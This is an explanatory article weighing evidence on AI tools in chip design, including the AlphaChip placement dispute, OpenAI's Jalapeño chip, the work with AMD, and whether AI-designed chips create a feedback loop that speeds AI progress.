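AlphaChip beat the human expert on Ariane, but on the two larger designs it used more wire than Cadence's placer, annealing or the human experts. On MemPool Group, the layout from Cadence's placer also drew 4% less power than AlphaChip's. A Cadence tool finished all the layouts, which may have favoured Cadence's placer, but that wouldn't explain why annealing and the human experts also did better. AlphaChip's best results were in timing, where it had better total negative slack than annealing in six of nine cases across three processes.

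Goldie and colleagues also suspected that Cadence might have improved its placer by building on their work. Cheng and colleagues therefore tested Ariane with a version of the placer that predated the *Nature* paper. The resulting layout used 0.88 metres of wire, still well below AlphaChip's 1.01.

One of the original criticisms of AlphaChip, that it benefited from starting positions produced by a commercial tool, has weakened. Google used these rough positions to group the standard cells, a step missing from the *Nature* paper, and Kahng's group found in 2023 that this shortened the wiring by up to 10%. Goldie and colleagues then reported that the positions made almost no difference on a TPU block. A reader of *Communications of the ACM* objected that this was a single, sparsely filled block on which a bad layout was unlikely anyway. But when Kahng's group repeated its test on Ariane with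 the newer code, it also found that the starting positions hardly mattered.

### A low cost and a good chip

AlphaChip can outperform a human expert on the cost function it minimizes and still produce a worse layout. On BlackParrot in ASAP7, AlphaChip's layout had a cost of 0.91, compared with 1.19 for the expert's. After routing, however, the expert's layout had 27% less wire, used 2% less power and had a worst slack of −89 picoseconds, compared with −201 for AlphaChip's.

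Cheng and colleagues checked how often this happens with 30 AlphaChip layouts of Ariane. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if ranking the layouts by cost gives the same order as the final measurement and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.40 for wire length and 0.32 for power, but only 0.05 for worst slack. The layout with the lower cost therefore had the better worst slack in only about 53% of pairs, close to the 50% expected by chance.

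Goldie and colleagues reply that machine learning often works even when the training target is only loosely related to the goal, and that language models learn from the noisy task of predicting the next word. They also criticised the 2023 version of this check for leaving out layouts with a high cost. The new version also leaves them out, which probably lowers the correlations because fairly good layouts are harder to rank. But a company choosing among good layouts has to rank them too. Annealing minimises the same cost, so it has the same weakness.

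### What only Google can settle

The public tests apply an agent trained on TPU blocks to ordinary processors. Google applies it to new TPU blocks, which may be much more like its training examples, so it could well do better there. Markov reads a 2022 paper by Google researchers as showing that pre-training improves quality only when the agent has been trained on essentially the same design. Pre-training would still be useful to a company that revises a block many times, but this is a narrower claim than the one in *Nature*.

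To check Google's claim, outsiders would need the TPU blocks, the training set and layouts of the same blocks from other placers, and Google has released none of these. Google could provide more evidence without revealing TPU data by running AlphaChip on the public circuits its critics use. Goldie and colleagues point to a 2021 follow-up on circuits from a public contest, but Markov says those circuits have only a handful of macros each. Communications of the ACM asked Google for benchmark results in 2024 but received none.

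*Nature* investigated the dispute and did not retract the paper. In September 2023 it warned readers that critics had questioned the performance claims, and a day later it retracted Kahng's commentary, according to Retraction Watch's *Nature flags doubts over Google AI study, pulls commentary* (2023). Goldie and colleagues quote an April 2024 letter in which an editor found little to correct. The journal removed the warning when it published the addendum. Its decision carries some weight because the editors organised a second peer review, but they have not published a comparison of AlphaChip with other placers. Google says that a second team there reproduced the results before the code was released. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no successful outside reproduction published in a journal or at a conference.

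### Newer placers

Researchers have since tried to fix several of AlphaChip's weaknesses. According to *Coarse-to-Fine Macro Placement via Evolutionary Search and Critical Macro Tuning* (2026), ChiPFormer learns from stored placements, which reduces the training needed on a new circuit, and MaskRegulate improves an existing layout instead of building one from scratch. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* replaces the fixed cost function with a reward learned from experts' layouts. Other researchers have stopped placing macros one by one. *EGGPlacer* (2026) uses a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, and describes an earlier diffusion model that positions all the macros together. Reinforcement learning is still used, for example in *DiversePlace* (2026).

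Learned placers have struggled to beat older methods. Markov notes in a later version of his preprint that no reinforcement-learning entry finished in the top five of an open research contest in 2023. His 2024 article also cites a Chinese comparison of seven placement methods on 20 circuits, in which the learned placers did worse than RePlAce and other conventional programs. AutoDMP, which also beat the learned placers, uses Bayesian optimisation to tune the settings of a conventional placer. Thomas Andersen, one of the three engineers behind DSO.ai, said in 2026 that attempts to use reinforcement learning inside the core layout algorithms had not really worked. His employer sells conventional placers, but it also had good reason to adopt a learned one that worked better.

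## Whether AI is speeding up its own hardware

A few percent less power is worth having, but some people in the industry expect much more from AI in chip design. They expect a feedback loop, in which AI designs better chips, developers use those chips to build better AI, and that AI designs better chips again. The argument has four premises:

1. AI tools improve chips or shorten their design.
2. The improved chips run or train AI.
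3. Design limits the supply of computing more than factories, memory or power do.
4. The extra computing yields AI that designs better still, and the returns don't soon shrink.

DSO.ai probably improves chips by a few percent in power. None of the gains in the earlier table is for a chip identified as an AI accelerator, but nine of the ten largest chip companies use the program, so some AI chips have presumably benefited. DSO.ai fits the last premise badly, because extra computing mostly lets it run more trials. In the earlier bell-curve illustration, sixty times as many random runs (600 instead of 10) only doubled the expected gain, from about 1.5% to 3%. That is a weak basis for a feedback loop, although a program that learns may do better than random search.

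Google has used AlphaChip's layouts in three generations of the TPUs that run its AI. Whether those layouts are better than a conventional placer's is disputed. AlphaChip is also a specialized program, so advances in chatbots don't improve its layouts.

Language models fit the argument better because the chips they help design also run language models.

### What a language model can change

DSO.ai mostly leaves the RTL alone and looks for better ways to lay it out. A language-model agent can rewrite the RTL, then run the tools to see whether the new version is better. For example, a circuit written as a×b + a×c needs two multipliers and an adder. Rewriting it as a×(b+c) gives the same answer with a narrower adder and a single, slightly wider multiplier. Changing the placement settings can't do this. Synthesis tools make some simple changes of this kind themselves, but an agent can also try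 larger ones, such as a different internal structure for the multiplier.

According to Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months*, Richard Ho, who leads OpenAI's hardware program, says his engineers start hundreds of agents that work overnight on verification, timing and area. The agents read the tools' logs, work out what went wrong, and adjust the parameters and the flow. This adjustment is close to what DSO.ai does.

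Rewriting RTL can change what a circuit computes, a risk that tuning a layout tool mostly avoids. Someone has to prove or test that each new version still behaves correctly. Arithmetic circuits are well suited to rewriting because their correct outputs are known exactly, and software can often prove two versions equivalent. A processor designed from a written specification is harder to check because there may be no earlier version to compare it with.

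Synopsys also has its own agent systems, including AgentEngineer, introduced in 2025, and Autopilot, and its website already lists multi-agent workflows among its products. On 30 September 2026, Synopsys (2026) announced a multi-year agreement with OpenAI to develop a specialised model called GPT-Synopsys. Engineers would give it a design goal, and its agents would run Synopsys's tools, interpret the results, make changes and repeat, then return a verified result for the engineers to review. *OpenAI 同新思达成合作，共同开发 GPT-Synopsys 芯片设计模型* (杨, 2026) reports that OpenAI gets a licence to the tools for this work and that the two companies will share revenue. *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design* (Uko, 2026) also describes the model in the future tense. GPT-Synopsys is therefore evidence of what both companies expect to sell, but it can't yet support any claim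 about better chips.

### Jalapeño's smaller circuits

The strongest recent evidence comes from Jalapeño, OpenAI's first chip, which is for inference (running trained models to answer requests). OpenAI did the core design and Broadcom contributed specialist knowledge, according to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026).

In November 2026 OpenAI reported that o3-mini, a small model from early 2025, had reduced cell area by about 13% in the chip's vector unit and 10% in its matrix unit. The matrix unit does the large multiplications that make up most of a language model's work, and the vector unit handles many of the operations in between. In August, *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, had put the vector unit's reduction at 8%, citing OpenAI. The two figures may measure different things, or OpenAI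 may have improved the unit or the way it calculates the reduction since August.

OpenAI's baseline is better than in most of the DSO.ai announcements. Its president, Greg Brockman, said that the models started from components people had already optimised, and that human designers would have needed weeks to find the same improvements (Briefly, *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations*). Savings of 10% or more are also hard to attribute to chance, unless the circuits were near their speed limit, where Kahng saw area vary by almost 11% between nearly identical runs. But OpenAI's figures don't show how much a language model adds over other automatic methods, such as the fixed rules researchers were already using to rewrite arithmetic circuits in 2022.

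Shrinking one circuit saves a smaller percentage of the whole chip's area, because the circuit is only part of the chip. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) says OpenAI's engineers reported in August a 56% improvement over a human baseline for one kind of multiplier, alongside the 10% smaller matrix unit. The percentage falls again when the saving is measured across the whole chip. If a unit fills 30% of a chip and shrinks by 13%, the chip shrinks by 0.30 × 0.13, or 3.9%, and a wafer holds about 4% more chips. OpenAI instead used the space to fit more computing into the chip, which is sensible but doesn't make the gain any larger.

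### What the nine months count

At the launch in June, OpenAI (2026) said that Jalapeño had gone from initial design to tape-out in nine months, which it believed to be the fastest development of any advanced high-performance chip. Shan and colleagues put the development time at about 16 months, counting from an earlier point to the same tape-out in November 2025.

According to ServeTheHome's account of the Hot Chips talk, the nine months run from the initial RTL, which puts the start around February 2025. The engineers' timeline shows an architecture concept in late 2024. Shan and colleagues count from the middle of 2024, when OpenAI was first hiring the team, and Jon Peddie Research also gives roughly 16 months.

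Futurum Group calls 18 to 24 months from concept to tape-out fast for an advanced AI chip. Jalapeño took about a year from concept, or 16 months from the first hiring. The saving is therefore between two months and a year, which is impressive for a new team but less than if one compared nine months with 18 or 24. Roach (2026) reports in *‘This is how AI should be used’* that OpenAI cut the typical timeline in half, which is at the favourable end of this range.

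It isn't clear how much of the saving came from AI. In its launch announcement, OpenAI credits close work between its software and hardware teams, Broadcom's expertise and its own models, without estimating how much each contributed. Futurum Group adds that Broadcom had spent a decade developing the packaging methods that a chip like this needs. Shan and colleagues take the schedule as proof that AI is accelerating chip design, but they also mention heavy spending, pragmatic decisions and a very strong team. The engineers also used XLS, a hardware language that let them make major changes up to the day they froze the RTL.

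Futurum Group suggests watching whether the second generation arrives faster. That would help show whether AI is speeding up design, although a team that has already designed one chip should be quicker the second time anyway.

### Where the work per watt comes from

OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that the company's Jalapeño chip does 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems. OpenAI ran three openly available language models on InferenceX, SemiAnalysis's public benchmark, and divided the output by each chip's rated power. On Kimi K2.5, the largest of the three, Jalapeño processed about 18,200 tokens (pieces of words) per second per kilowatt, compared with about 11,900 for the GB300. Shan and colleagues watched the runs in OpenAI's laboratory, but OpenAI supplied the numbers. The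 tests also used short single exchanges, which are easier to tune for than long agent sessions.

OpenAI hasn't published how much of the gain came from architecture and how much from AI-optimised circuits, but a rough calculation puts a limit on the circuits' share. Suppose the vector and matrix units used all of the chip's power, and their power fell by 13% along with their area. The chip would then do the same work with 87% of the power, or 1.15 times the work per watt. If the units used only 30% of the chip's power, it would do 1.04 times the work per watt. Unless the circuits saved far more power than area, most of the 1.5 to 1.9 times gain must have come from something else.

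Most of it seems to come from the architecture, which people chose. TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño* points to the nearby slice of memory that each group of cores has. Moving data around a chip takes a lot of power, and this layout lets the model's weights and its working record of the conversation stay close to the circuits that use them. The array that multiplies matrices also holds the weights in place while the inputs stream past, as Google's TPU does. OpenAI credits the joint design of chip, memory, network and software.

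Some of the lead also comes from timing. Jalapeño uses a newer generation of memory than the Nvidia chips in the comparison, and Shan and colleagues consider Nvidia's Rubin, which uses the same generation, a fairer rival. Jalapeño's peak is 13.4 petaflops (thousand trillion operations per second) at 700 watts, and a Rubin die of similar size reaches 17.5 at 900 to 1,150 watts. That is about 19 teraflops per watt for Jalapeño and 15 to 19 for Rubin, in slightly different number formats. The effect of better arithmetic circuits should be most visible in this ratio, and Jalapeño's is somewhere between equal to Rubin's and a quarter higher. Jalapeño still beat Rubin's early published results on output per megawatt, which again suggests that its main advantage is in keeping the arithmetic units busy.

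AI may have contributed more by writing software than by designing circuits. OpenAI says that for selected parts of one model, AI-written code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times faster on Jalapeño than code written by its experts. With the help of its models, the team also got three language models that weren't in the original plan running well within two months. These gains are large, but developers could get similar ones without a new chip by using the same models to write faster code for the Nvidia chips they already own.

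### The work with AMD

AMD's results are a better test of whether the method works outside OpenAI. AMD has designed graphics processors (GPUs) for many years, so its engineers' circuits should be hard to improve on. OpenAI reported PPA gains of up to 14% on AMD's GPU circuits, in five months instead of about a year. GPUs can train models as well as run them, so these gains could also benefit training, which OpenAI did not design Jalapeño for.

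The 14% in the headline of Ferreira (2026), *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA*, is the best result among individual circuits, though it sounds like a gain for the whole GPU. The overall gain will depend on how much of the GPU those circuits fill. A single percentage for PPA also has to combine power, performance and area somehow, and a 14% cut in area is worth something different from a 14% rise in clock rate.

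The time saving shrinks in the same way when AI speeds up only part of a project. If a chip takes 24 months and AI halves one six-month stage, the project finishes three months, or 12.5%, sooner. To halve the whole schedule, AI has to speed up nearly everything, including verification, the testing that can take up to 70% of a project's effort. Ho's agents work on verification, so this is possible, but the results with AMD don't show that it has happened.

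### What limits the supply of computing

The premise that design is the main limit looks weakest. Jalapeño taped out in November 2025, and OpenAI planned to start using it by the end of 2026. Shan and colleagues expect production to grow gradually over 2027, with most of the output late in the year. On that schedule, large-volume production would come more than three years after the first hiring, and much of that wait would remain even if design were instant.

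Several physical limits constrain this schedule. In September 2025 Tom's Hardware reported shortages of advanced memory and of the packaging TSMC uses to join it to processors, and noted that neither OpenAI nor Broadcom controls the supply. After the launch in June 2026, Futurum Group still called packaging the industry's chokepoint and thought it could hold back deployment more than design ever did. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, says demand for AI computing continues to exceed supply, according to Jon Peddie Research. Shan and colleagues say that OpenAI is short of electricity for its data centres, not money or floor space, and that new grid connections take much longer than new chips.

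Finishing a design sooner does little good if the finished chip has to wait for packaging and power, but a better design can still help. A data centre with a fixed 100 megawatts gets 1.5 times as much work from chips that do 1.5 times as much per watt, so a power shortage makes efficient designs more valuable. Someone who believes in the loop can therefore concede that design isn't the main limit and still argue that better design adds computing. Smaller processors similarly help when wafers are scarce, though they don't help much when memory is the scarce part.

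Jalapeño is built only for inference, which also weakens the loop, but perhaps less than it seems. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reports that OpenAI remains highly dependent on Nvidia and others because the chip isn't designed for training. But agents that design chips need inference, and so does reinforcement learning, in which a model generates huge numbers of attempts to learn from. OpenAI has already run one of its coding models on Jalapeño samples. Moving customers' requests to Jalapeño could also free other chips for training, if there is enough power for both.

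### A strong loop or a weak one

Suppose AI-designed circuits give a developer 4% more computing. The total effect depends on how much further improvement that 4% brings. If each round produces half the gain of the one before, the total is 4 + 2 + 1 + …, or 8%, so the loop can be real and still add very little. If each round produces 90% of the one before, the total is 40%, spread over many generations of chips. The total keeps growing without limit only if each round produces at least as much as the one before.

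Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, who led the work on AlphaChip, expect a strong feedback loop. They founded Ricursive Intelligence to build AI that designs chips, aiming for better chips and better AI to improve each other. The best argument for their view is how fast the AI models that design chips are improving. OpenAI got its savings in Jalapeño from o3-mini, which is far behind the models of late 2026, and it has since used GPT-6 Astra on whole processor cores, including one designed from a specification. An AI that can redesign an entire architecture could find much larger gains than one that trims a multiplier, since most of Jalapeño's advantage seems to come from its architecture.

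This argument is reasonable, but it mixes two causes. Language models have improved since early 2025 because companies bought far more computing power and found better training methods. AI-designed chips contributed almost nothing, because Jalapeño had not yet entered service. Better AI can keep producing better chips for years without those chips contributing much to AI's progress. A circuit that people and programs have already optimised also has less left to remove, so the next 10% will probably be harder to find.

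OpenAI calls its own loop a "flywheel", and much of it depends on revenue. Better infrastructure leads to better models and products, which bring in money for the next generation of infrastructure. That may well be true, but the loop would also work if human engineers designed every chip, so it isn't evidence that AI is speeding up chip design.

In 2025 Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, distinguished three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves the algorithms and code used to build AI. In the chip-technology loop, AI improves the chips, and in the chip-production loop, AI and robots build more factories and make more chips. New code can be in use the same day, but a new chip design has to go through a factory, and a new factory takes years to build. Jalapeño's smaller circuits belong to the chip-technology loop, while the code that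 ran 1.5 to 1.8 times faster belongs to the software loop. On the evidence so far, the software loop is faster and stronger.

People who stress verification, manufacturing and power as constraints make the more convincing case about the next few years. Their case is weaker for the long run, because AI could eventually help with those steps too. But that would take progress in the chip-production loop, including building factories and power stations, which layout optimisers and models that rewrite RTL don't do.

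### Who controls the tools

Any company that wants to take part also needs design tools, and three suppliers hold most of that market. In late May 2025 the US government restricted their sales of EDA software to China, then lifted the restrictions in early July as part of a trade deal. In December 2025 Nvidia bought $2 billion of Synopsys shares. The small minority stake doesn't give Nvidia control, but the largest seller of AI chips now owns part of a company whose tools its competitors use. OpenAI, which is developing GPT-Synopsys with Synopsys, is a large Nvidia customer and, with Jalapeño, also designs chips that replace some of Nvidia's.
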